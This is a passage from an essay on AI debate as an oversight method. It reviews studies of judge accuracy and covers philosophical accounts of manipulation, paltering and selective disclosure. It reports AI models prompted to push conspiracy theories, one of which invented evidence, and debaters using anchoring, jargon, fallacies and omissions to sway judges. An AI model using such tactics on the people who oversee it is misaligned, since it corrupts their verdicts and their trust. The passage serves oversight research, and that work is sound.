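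The third reply is to test the judge on questions with known answers. If only 75% of the claims that a judge rates 90% likely are true, the judge's odds should have been 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that people who judged claims about COVID-19 were overconfident in this way, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. They were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, but less so after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better).

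Such a test shows that a judge overreacts in general, but not which argument caused the overreaction. A correction that works for medical claims may also fail for engineering ones.

People who don't find out the right answers may learn very little about whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For some participants the adviser defended the right answer to each of the first four questions, and for others the wrong answer to each. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Among participants who had learned the right answer after every conversation, the reliable adviser persuaded 95% on the fifth question and the unreliable one persuaded 61%. Among those who had not, the reliable adviser persuaded 90% and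 the unreliable one 89%.

### Where evidence and truth come apart

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman judged social practices, including argument and testimony, by whether they increase the true beliefs of the people they affect. By this standard, which he developed under the name truth-conduciveness, a debate protocol is good if it tends to raise the judge's credence in the right answer.

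Persuasion that keeps belief in proportion to the evidence usually also moves it towards the truth. This holds for the judge who starts at 40% and knows the true pass rates. If the bracket is sound, it passes nine times in ten, which raises the judge's credence that it is sound to 67%, and fails one time in ten, which lowers that credence to 9%. On average, the credence rises from 40% to 61%. If the bracket is unsound, the judge's average credence that it is unsound rises from 60% to 74%. Goldman argued that people who follow Bayes' rule with accurate likelihoods can in general expect to move towards the truth.

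That holds only on average. If the load gauge is faulty, a judge who correctly moves to 67% has moved away from the truth. If the bracket is sound, a judge who moves to 90% because of jargon ends up closer to the truth than the evidence justified. The starting point also matters. A judge who starts at 5% out of prejudice against the manufacturer and correctly multiplies the odds by 3 ends at 14%, and still passes the proportion check.

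Whole groups of judges can also do better by one criterion and worse by the other. In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question an AI model they knew was usually right. Its first answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. For someone who knew only this, the model's answer would have had a likelihood ratio of 3.

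Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. On average, they then moved towards the model's own answer as if it had a ratio of 2.9, while the other participants moved as if it had a ratio of 5. By this rough measure, reading both sides kept people's changes of belief in proportion to the evidence. But the participants who moved further had the better Brier score, at 0.329 against 0.376. Recchia and colleagues explain that they did better because they deferred to a model that was usually right. The participants who had read both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when accuracy matters most for oversight.

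The ratio of 3 is only a rough benchmark, because participants did not know the exact figure and heard more from the model than its answer. An average of 2.9 could also result from some people moving much too far and others hardly moving. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. In the version published in March 2026 by AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, Recchia and colleagues stress that these disappointing results come from simple protocols and are weak evidence about better ones.

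### What debate does to accuracy

Researchers can measure how well a protocol leads judges to the truth by running it on questions with known answers and comparing how often the judges are right before and after. Two recent studies did this with judges who already had beliefs about the topic.

| Study | Protocol | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
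| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions concerned little-known technologies, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the technology, so accuracy before the debate could be below the 50% expected from guessing.

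The change from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead, and its judges were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply what they learned by asking another group about a related point that the debate had not covered. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which could still be due to chance.

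*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 with 34 sceptics. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream judges and 4.7 for the sceptics, though the second figure could be due to chance. Much of the lead among mainstream judges came from keeping right answers, which they gave up in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Both studies assigned the consultant's position without regard to the truth, so debate might have had a smaller lead over open consultancy.

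The results for AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues imitated people's prior views by instructing some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Among these judges, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% but left GPT-5.2 at about 52%. Among judges without such instructions, debate lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

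Elasky and colleagues found a pattern that may explain some of this variation. They paired stronger models that solved programming problems and visual puzzles with weaker models that judged the solutions. Adding a critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was already better at this than the judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and its objections did not help.

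Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions with little effort before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique, with no replies from either side, gave the judge nearly all the benefit. On tasks where the judge can check a solution directly, an overseer may not need to run the later rounds.

### Adding more judges

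If judges make mistakes independently, a majority of them can be more accurate than any one of them. Three judges each right 61.3% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 67% of the time. But voting makes the verdict less accurate when the average judge is wrong more often than right. Three judges each right 41.3% of the time, as people were before the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, would reach the right verdict only 37% of the time.

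Carro and colleagues grouped the human judgments from their debates and counted them as votes. Accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Under weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. The individual judges in the pooled debates were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debates, and voting added between one and four points.

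Talking to each other did not make the human judges more accurate. After hearing a debate, groups of two to four discussed it for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion did more harm on panels made up of copies of one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. On panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. On panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

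This could mean that false positions are more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, which would be a problem for debate. Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, that the copies with false beliefs held to their instructions more firmly. The pattern also reversed on panels that mixed different models. On those with seven members, the correct minority gave way 11.1% of the time and the mistaken minority 27.8%. The members of the mixed panels also had invented demographic identities, so it is unclear whether the mix of models caused the reversal. An overseer with several judges would do well to record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

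### Whether the truth has an advantage

Training with debate requires the truth to have some advantage, because otherwise a debater could win just as often by defending falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked for such an advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model, which argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

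In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger. But large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour.

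One participant in the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, was 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the conversation, the participant was 99% confident. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100 would warrant a change of that size, but GPT-4o had made its evidence up. A proportion check would have flagged the jump even before anyone examined the evidence, because few arguments are that strong.

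Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they promoted a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they opposed one. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour. In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate information. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. The instruction changed how the model argued but did not make the listeners any better at recognising falsehood. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not do so.

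These conversations are closer to consultancy than to debate, because nobody argued for the other side. Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is about cases where someone answers the lie, and the corrections in the first experiment are better evidence on that. After the model had argued for a conspiracy, participants had a second conversation in which an AI model rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants knew by then that the first model had misled them, and nobody answered the rebuttal, which are two advantages an honest debater doesn't have.

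The consultancies in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* suggest that being right helps a consultant persuade. Consultants who were right changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, while those who were wrong changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had started with the right one. This gap may partly reflect differences between the judges, since people who start out right may know more about the subject.

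Jones and colleagues found evidence for that explanation when they combined their four experiments. Among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, an AI adviser was only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed when it argued for the truth. Among those who were 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points. Nearly all of the increase came from confident participants who were right, because they were much harder to mislead than less confident ones. Confident participants who were wrong were only a little harder to correct.

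The truth therefore seems to have an advantage mainly when listeners already know something that conflicts with the falsehood. This is a problem for debate because its judges usually lack such knowledge. An opponent could supply it, but Jones and colleagues' participants had no opponent. Whether an opponent can restore the truth's advantage for an unsure judge probably depends on whether the judge can verify what the opponent says, as it did for the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study.

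The persuader's skill may also matter. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Arguing for the wrong answer might reduce a more capable debater's success less, but the experiment was too small to show that humans and GPT-5 differ in this way.

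*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they agreed with, and presents this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim. But the models sometimes produced better arguments for the positions they disagreed with. The debates were about subjective questions, so the result concerns sincerity more than truth.

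### What an accuracy rate certifies

The 70.1% accuracy from the COVID-19 debates is an imperfect guide to how far an overseer should trust the verdict on the bracket. With 448 debates, the usual margin of error is about 4 points either way, and somewhat more because each person judged several debates. A larger problem is that the rate may not hold for a different combination of debaters, judges and questions. Accuracy after debate was 57.6% when people judged unfamiliar technologies, and some AI judges became less accurate. The rate may also change once training changes how the debaters argue.

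Even a perfectly measured accuracy rate for judges in debates about brackets would apply equally to every verdict. If judges are right 70% of the time, the overseer can reasonably start with 70% credence in any verdict, whether the judge followed the load tests or was impressed by jargon.

The overseer can narrow the group of judgments. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debates, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. The overseer could then count only judges with engineering training, then only those who started near 40%, then only those who heard about a load test. Each step makes the group more like the case at hand and leaves fewer debates to count. Once the group contains only this judge and this debate, there is no rate to measure. The overseer can therefore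 use truth-conduciveness to certify a protocol but not a single change of mind. To find out whether this judge was right to move from 40% to 90%, the overseer has to examine the evidence the judge heard.

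## Whether the judge was manipulated

A judge whose belief is well supported may still object to how a debater brought it about. Writers on the ethics of persuasion discuss such objections under the heading of manipulation. They agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what the examples have in common.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, defines using the work of Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. The persuader must change someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the person must change it because they recognise those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. By this definition, the bracket's defender does not rationally persuade a judge who hears the load tests but changes their mind because of the jargon, or one who reads about the alloy and is convinced by a different reason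 found there. We wouldn't call the second case manipulation, so a manipulator must do more than fail to persuade rationally.

### Going around the judge's reasoning

One common view is that a manipulator bypasses or subverts the other person's capacity to reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subliminal advertisements probably don't work this way, and a definition modelled on them would exclude guilt trips, nagging and most other everyday manipulation, because the victims still deliberate.

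*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick works only because the voters reason about what they hear and conclude that the politician shares their values. A defender of the common view can reply that the politician subverts their reasoning instead of bypassing it. The same reply covers officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law, and a doctor who exploits a patient's existing bias. Gorin's doctor wants a patient to refuse a treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients die, knowing that she would insist on it if she heard that 90% survive. The bracket's opponent could do the same by saying that one bracket in five failed, rather than saying that four in five held.

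If "bypassing reason" means using any influence that is not a reason, this definition of manipulation is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing up for a job interview, which is meant to impress but is little evidence of how the candidate dresses on other days. A debater that lays out its speech neatly does something similar.

### Influence that the judge does not notice

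Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, explains that they mean influence people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of if they tried to understand what was affecting their decision. The definition fits the doctor's choice of statistic. It also separates manipulation from coercion, since a threat works only if the victim notices it.

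However, some manipulation is obvious. Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's example of a father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In one of Gorin's examples, a man openly tempts a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to drink, so that he will get the promotion they both want.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. If a car buyer sees through a salesperson's appeal to pride, then by this definition the salesperson has not manipulated that buyer, despite using the same tactic as with other customers. Policymakers might then prefer teaching people to spot manipulation to restraining those who practise it. In AI debate, the equivalent would be to warn judges about jargon without restricting debaters' use of it.

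### Trickery and pressure

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, violates several of these ideals by feeding Othello's suspicion and jealousy. Noggle's account also covers people who say nothing false, such as a man who reminds his partner that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue about the holidays.

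Whether an influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer believes in. Noggle compares this to lying, where a person who asserts something they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. So a racist who stirs up fear of another group, sincerely thinking the fear is justified, is not manipulating, though Noggle thinks the racist may be doing something worse. Similarly, a debater that used jargon, mistaking it for rigour, would not be manipulating the judge.

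This account has difficulty with nagging and peer pressure, which can work without giving the victim a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. But Iago manipulates Othello without needing to pressure him, and most of these philosophers claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

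Noggle has since tried to unite the two kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his 2025 proposal that every manipulator induces a mistake, and that in cases of pressure the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement. But pressure may not always induce that mistake. A parent who buys a phone to end a teenager's nagging may have judged correctly that the peace was worth the price of the phone.

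Pressure can change a judge's verdict without changing what the judge believes, and a protocol could check for this. If the defender says that any competent engineer would have approved the bracket by now, the judge has a motive to approve it but little reason to think it will hold. A judge who gives in may approve the bracket while privately putting its chances of holding at 50%. An overseer could look for such gaps by collecting the judge's credence separately and keeping it from the debaters. The check would miss judges who had talked themselves into believing the verdict.

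### Manipulating with good arguments

Gorin claims that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. Suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. Until then, they try to earn your trust by giving you sensible advice, making true claims that you can check and criticising other people for lying. Then they have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. You have believed only what you had good reason to believe. Still, if you later read about the plan in their journal, Gorin thinks you could reasonably say that they had been manipulating you.

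In another of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming and knows that voters dislike her climate policies. She argues persuasively for popular policies on other issues, wins and then enacts her climate policies. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for her, even if the popular policies were the right ones. Manipulators choose reasons for their effectiveness, so they will sometimes give good reasons because those work best.

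The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". It argues that this definition is hard to assess without specifying which kind of reasons matters, such as moral reasons, a person's own reasons or reasons that would hold whatever the person believed. This is less of a problem in debate, where the judge has a set question and the relevant reasons are the evidence bearing on the answer.

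Klenk's definition replaces the bad intention with a lack of care. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons they have for doing so. Klenk's example in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is a politician who is indifferent to the environment but makes good arguments for protecting it because voters care. The definition also covers people who sulk to get their way without planning to mislead anyone. A persuader can avoid manipulation without caring about the other person's goals. For example, someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a medicine need not care about everyone who reads it, provided they want the poster to show readers the reasons for taking it.

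By this standard, many parents are manipulators, because they often just want a small child to put on a coat. Klenk accepts this, but he thinks manipulation is not always wrong and is wrong where the situation calls for persuasion. Judging a debate is surely such a situation.

### Emotion as a response to reasons

Emotional appeals are not manipulative in themselves. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. McKenna describes a video of factory farming with very little narration. The video gives viewers reasons to think that factory farming is wrong without stating them, and a viewer who changes their mind in response may be as rational as someone who changes their mind after reading the same reasons in an argument.

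Whether an emotion is a response to reasons depends partly on what it leads the judge to do. Suppose the debater arguing against the bracket describes how a machine operator could lose a hand if it broke. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before approving the bracket, but it is not evidence that the bracket will break. If the judge thought there was a 90% chance that the bracket would hold, fear of the injury could appropriately lead the judge to require 99% for approval, but it should not lower the judge's credence to 60%. An overseer can distinguish these two effects only if the protocol records the judge's credence and the standard for approval separately.

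### A debater trained to win

Suppose the bracket's defender quotes real load tests and wins the debate. The table shows what would make this manipulation under each account, and what a checker would have to find out.

| Account | The defender manipulates the judge if it ... | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | stops the judge from reasoning properly about the tests | How the judge reasoned |
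| Hidden influence | moves the judge in a way the judge does not notice | What moved the judge and whether the judge could have noticed |
| Trickery | tries to give the judge a belief or emotion that it considers faulty | What the defender believes and intends |
| Pressure | makes it unpleasant for the judge to disagree | Whether the judge felt pressed |
| Failure to track reasons | deliberately chooses its words without regard to the evidence | Why the defender chose them |
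| Carelessness | does not care whether its words show the judge the evidence | What it would have said if something else worked better |

On the last two accounts, even a sound speech seems manipulative. Training rewarded the defender for winning, so it learned to quote tests because judges respond to them. If jargon had won more often, it would have learned to use jargon. Its good and bad speeches would then be manipulative for the same reason, and the judge could not use these accounts to tell them apart. The accounts are more useful to the people who design the training, because they identify a fault in the reward. If a model cannot be careless or deliberate about anything, no debater would count as manipulative under these accounts, and the judge still could not use them to tell good speeches from bad ones.

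Klenk suggests that researchers could test for carelessness by modelling what an influencer would have done in other circumstances. This is hard with a politician but easier with an AI system, which an experimenter can rerun under different conditions. The experimenter could tell one copy of the defender that the judge checks figures, and another that the judge ignores figures and admires technical language. If the second copy drops the load tests, the defender was quoting them only because they persuaded the judge. Keeping them would be some evidence of care, unless the copy had recognised the experiment.

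Trickery is harder to establish because it depends on intention. Noggle concedes that outsiders can seldom identify it even in people. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, they would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own motives, but an overseer cannot rely on a debater to do this. The intention is clear only when the protocol assigns a debater an answer it has already rejected, because the instructions then show that it is trying to make the judge believe something it considers false. But the debater has this aim in everything it says in support of that answer, including the accurate quotations.

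One way to avoid judging the debater's aims is to ask whether something other than a reason moved the judge. McKenna distinguishes the kind of persuasion someone attempts from whether the resulting change of mind is rational, and an overseer can investigate the second without settling the first. This test would miss Gorin's patient liar, whose listeners respond only to good reasons until the lie.

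The other is to examine the protocol. Someone has to speak first in a debate, but the protocol can assign the order at random instead of letting the debaters compete for whichever position sways judges more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. Defenders of nudges often argue that some presentation is unavoidable, so choosing one deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia replies that a man on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

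This approach does not need a definition of manipulation that covers every case, and Cohen doubts that one exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill's advice for practical questions is to identify the feature of the influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem.

### What the judge agreed to

A judge has usually agreed to hear two partisans argue, but this may not entitle the debaters to use whatever works. In *Asking before arguing?*, Stevens and Casey (2023) consider whether even ordinary argument requires consent. Once people understand a reason, they cannot choose whether it affects their beliefs, so an argument can change their plans or sense of who they are without their permission. Stevens and Casey call this the autonomy worry. They reject a general duty to ask first because argument has its own permission structure, but they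 find that this structure does not always operate and that some cases may still require consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trickery in games may not be wrong at all, and a debate resembles a game in some ways. Someone who sits down to play poker has agreed to other players' bluffs, but not to marked cards. Similarly, by agreeing to the role, the bracket's judge has agreed to hear each debater's best case for one side. It is much less clear that the judge has agreed to shaming, flattery or a speech written to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. A general warning that the debaters want to win is weak evidence of consent to these tactics, because it does not mention them.

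The debater's intention also matters to whether it respects the judge. *Sophisms and contempt for autonomy* (Stevens, 2024) separates intentional fallacies, or sophisms, from honest mistakes in reasoning. Both can leave the listener with a badly supported belief. Argument has moral value because of its connection to respect for autonomy, and Stevens holds that only sophisms spoil this value and do moral harm. A debater that miscalculates the safety margin therefore wrongs the judge only if it does so deliberately.

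Even informed consent would answer only the judge's own complaint. The people who will work beside the machine have not agreed to let the judge be swayed by jargon when deciding whether its bracket is safe. A judge who agrees to be flattered also has no better evidence than one who was flattered without warning. An overseer who wants reliable verdicts therefore has a reason to limit partisan pressure even when every judge has accepted it.

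### The presentation-swap test

The presentation-swap test assumes that a judge who responds only to reasons should reach the same verdict however a debater presents them. The experimenter randomly assigns each judge to one of two versions of a debate, such as one with jargon and one in plain words. Both versions must contain the same claims, evidence and arguments. A difference in verdicts too large to be due to chance suggests that something other than a reason moved some of the judges.

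With human judges, the test needs a separate group for each version, because a person who has read one version will remember it when reading the other. An AI judge can read each version without having seen the other, so an overseer could run the test on a single debate before accepting its verdict.

Some shifts don't indicate manipulation. Judges may respond more strongly to the plain version because it helps them understand a reason, the load tests, that the jargon obscured. Asking them afterwards what the tests showed would help to identify such cases. A debater's style can also be evidence in itself. Suppose 60% of debaters who defend sound brackets seem confident, but only 30% of those who defend unsound ones do. Confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a judge who knows this is right to take it into account. But if training rewards confidence, debaters on both sides will learn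 to seem confident, and the ratio will fall towards 1.

The test can also produce a false pass. If jargon impresses half the judges and irritates the other half, the two effects may cancel out in the average, even though jargon decided many of the verdicts.

The number of judges needed to detect a technique's effect depends on the experiment's design. Suppose judges are evenly split when both sides speak plainly, and a technique moves 8.6% of verdicts to the side that uses it. By the usual statistical conventions, an experimenter needs about 520 judges per group to compare debates in which the defender uses the technique with debates in which neither side does. If the defender uses it in one group and the opponent uses it in the other, the difference between the groups is twice as large, and about 130 judges per group are enough.

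### Swaying the judges of detective stories

In their detective-story experiment from October 2026, Liu and colleagues had each side use each technique in some of the debates. They wrote one ordinary debate for each of four short stories with two suspects. Both sides first described the case, then made their accusations and finally answered each other. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases, leaving the other side's words unchanged. For each story, they made two such versions per side for each bias, which brought the total to 68 debates.

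They chose biases that earlier research had described in people or AI judges and that a debater could exploit through text alone:

| Bias | How the rewritten side exploited it | Shift towards that side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, or giving too much weight to an early point | It made one early reason the reference point and kept returning to it. | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooking fallacies | It used one of seven fallacies, such as a false choice between two options. | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
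| Trust in jargon | It described ordinary facts in legal or technical language. | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for length | It added a second supporting reason. | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The 369 participants each read one debate, chose the guilty suspect and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right. Overall, people chose a side more often when it used one of the techniques than when its opponent did, and the reported shift of 8.6 percentage points is half that difference. In an evenly balanced debate, this shift would raise the odds that a judge picks the side using the technique from even to about 1.4 to 1.

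The overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but any of the four separate shifts could be. Liu and colleagues planned for only about 80 judges per technique. They also found no evidence that the four techniques differed in strength, so the table does not show that length is the most effective.

Some of the shift may have been reasonable. The longer speeches added a reason and the facts behind it, and a judge who hears more relevant evidence for one side should often move towards that side. The anchored speeches also changed the content somewhat, because they brought an earlier point back into the argument. The fallacies changed the reasoning itself, and accepting bad reasoning is a mistake about content. Only the jargon condition came close to changing only the style. Its estimate of 7.2 points is similar to the overall figure, but the interval includes zero.

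The way the researchers selected debates also limits the result. They required each rewrite to sway at least one of six AI judges and replaced any that moved a judge the other way. The shift may therefore be better evidence about debaters trained to please an AI judge than about ordinary debates, because such training also selects for whatever moves the judge.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about six times in ten either way. But each story had the same speaking order in every version, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the first speakers may have had better material. Running each story in both orders would settle this.

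The experiment is also relevant to the idea that manipulation has to stay hidden. After the verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the debate. The 88 people who correctly identified the rewritten side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a technique may have helped people resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Only 30% of participants identified the right side and 11% the right technique, so an overseer should not expect judges to protect themselves.

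Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, but the stories in which physical evidence was prominent may just have been easier. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, as some courts and debating competitions do.

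### Counting tactics and measuring effects

A swap test measures an effect on judges, while a checker reading the transcript can count attempts at manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured both effects and attempts in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026). They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome because they think manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails.

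For the process, they counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. For the outcome, they measured how far people's beliefs and actions changed, which they call efficacy. The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Each went as follows:

1. Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100.
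2. Some discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, and the researchers either told it to use particular manipulative tactics or told it only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read information cards instead, which also favoured one side.
3. Participants rated their belief again and decided whether to commit themselves to an action and whether to put money behind it.

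Akbulut and colleagues found that the model used manipulative tactics when told to and could change what people believed and did. But how often it used them did not consistently predict how successful it was. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a test on British voters may be a poor guide to how Indian investors would react.

These were conversations with a single persuader, as in consultancy, so the size of the effects may not carry over to debate. Still, the weak link between tactics and success is a reason not to rely on a count of suspicious phrases in a transcript. The judge may have ignored all of them, or a speech without any may have exploited a bias that nobody thought to list. The efficacy measure records changes of mind without showing that manipulation caused them. People may have changed their minds because the model answered their questions well, which is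 why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy". A presentation swap helps because both versions contain the same good answers.

An overseer could also try to remove the influence of style by having another model rewrite both debaters' speeches in the same plain language and to a similar length before the judge reads them. This might work against jargon, but the rewriting model could drop an important qualification or make a weak argument seem clearer than it is, so someone would have to measure its errors too. Rewriting also would not help when a defender describes one successful load test and leaves out the four that failed.

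## Misleading with true statements

A defender who quotes one successful load test and leaves out four failures has said nothing false. The quotation is accurate and relevant, and the commitment log contains no contradiction.

### Omissions, palters and lies

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, describe a lie as having three elements, in which the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener comes to believe something false. A palter also intentionally creates a false impression, but without literally false words. For example, Zeckhauser, who plays tournament bridge, could truthfully say that he reached the finals of a world pairs championship. Listeners who don't know how many pairs reach the finals will overestimate this achievement.

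Paltering is actively saying true things in order to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by omission, in which someone passively fails to mention a relevant fact.

Selective disclosure means reporting some of the relevant evidence and omitting the rest because it would hurt one's case. It is a form of paltering if the speaker intends to create a false impression. But a debater may also omit a failed test because it thinks the test was faulty and wants the judge to reach the right answer.

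| Type | In the bracket debate | False words? | Aims at a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The bracket passed every load test." It failed five. | Yes | Yes |
| Palter | "No heat test has ever broken this bracket." Nobody ran one. | No | Yes |
| Lying by omission | The judge remarks that there seem to be no failures. The defender knows of five and stays silent. | No | Yes |
| Sincere selective disclosure | The defender leaves out a failure that it blames on a faulty test rig. | No | No |

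Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that palters, which are true but misleading statements, are harder to catch than lies, partly because a palterer can always claim that the listener misunderstood. Lie detection does not help much. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that search a model's internal activity for signs that it believes its own statement to be false, and the paper expressly excludes palters.

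A direct question can force a palterer to either lie or admit the truth. Rogers and colleagues cite a 1999 negotiation experiment by Schweitzer and Croson in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask directly never learned of the fault. Sellers are much more likely to reveal a problem when someone asks, although some lie. The judge in the bracket debate could ask how many load tests the report contains and how many the bracket passed. A refusal to answer would be visible in the commitment log, and a checker could check any answer against the report.

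### When an omission is manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers persuaders who sincerely believe a claim and hide true evidence that might turn the listener against it. Like Gorin, he thinks that people can manipulate others while giving them only good arguments. He calls the practice rational manipulation when it meets five conditions, which a consultant arguing for the bracket could meet as follows:

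1. **Persuasive aim.** The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim. The consultant wants the judge to believe that the bracket will hold.
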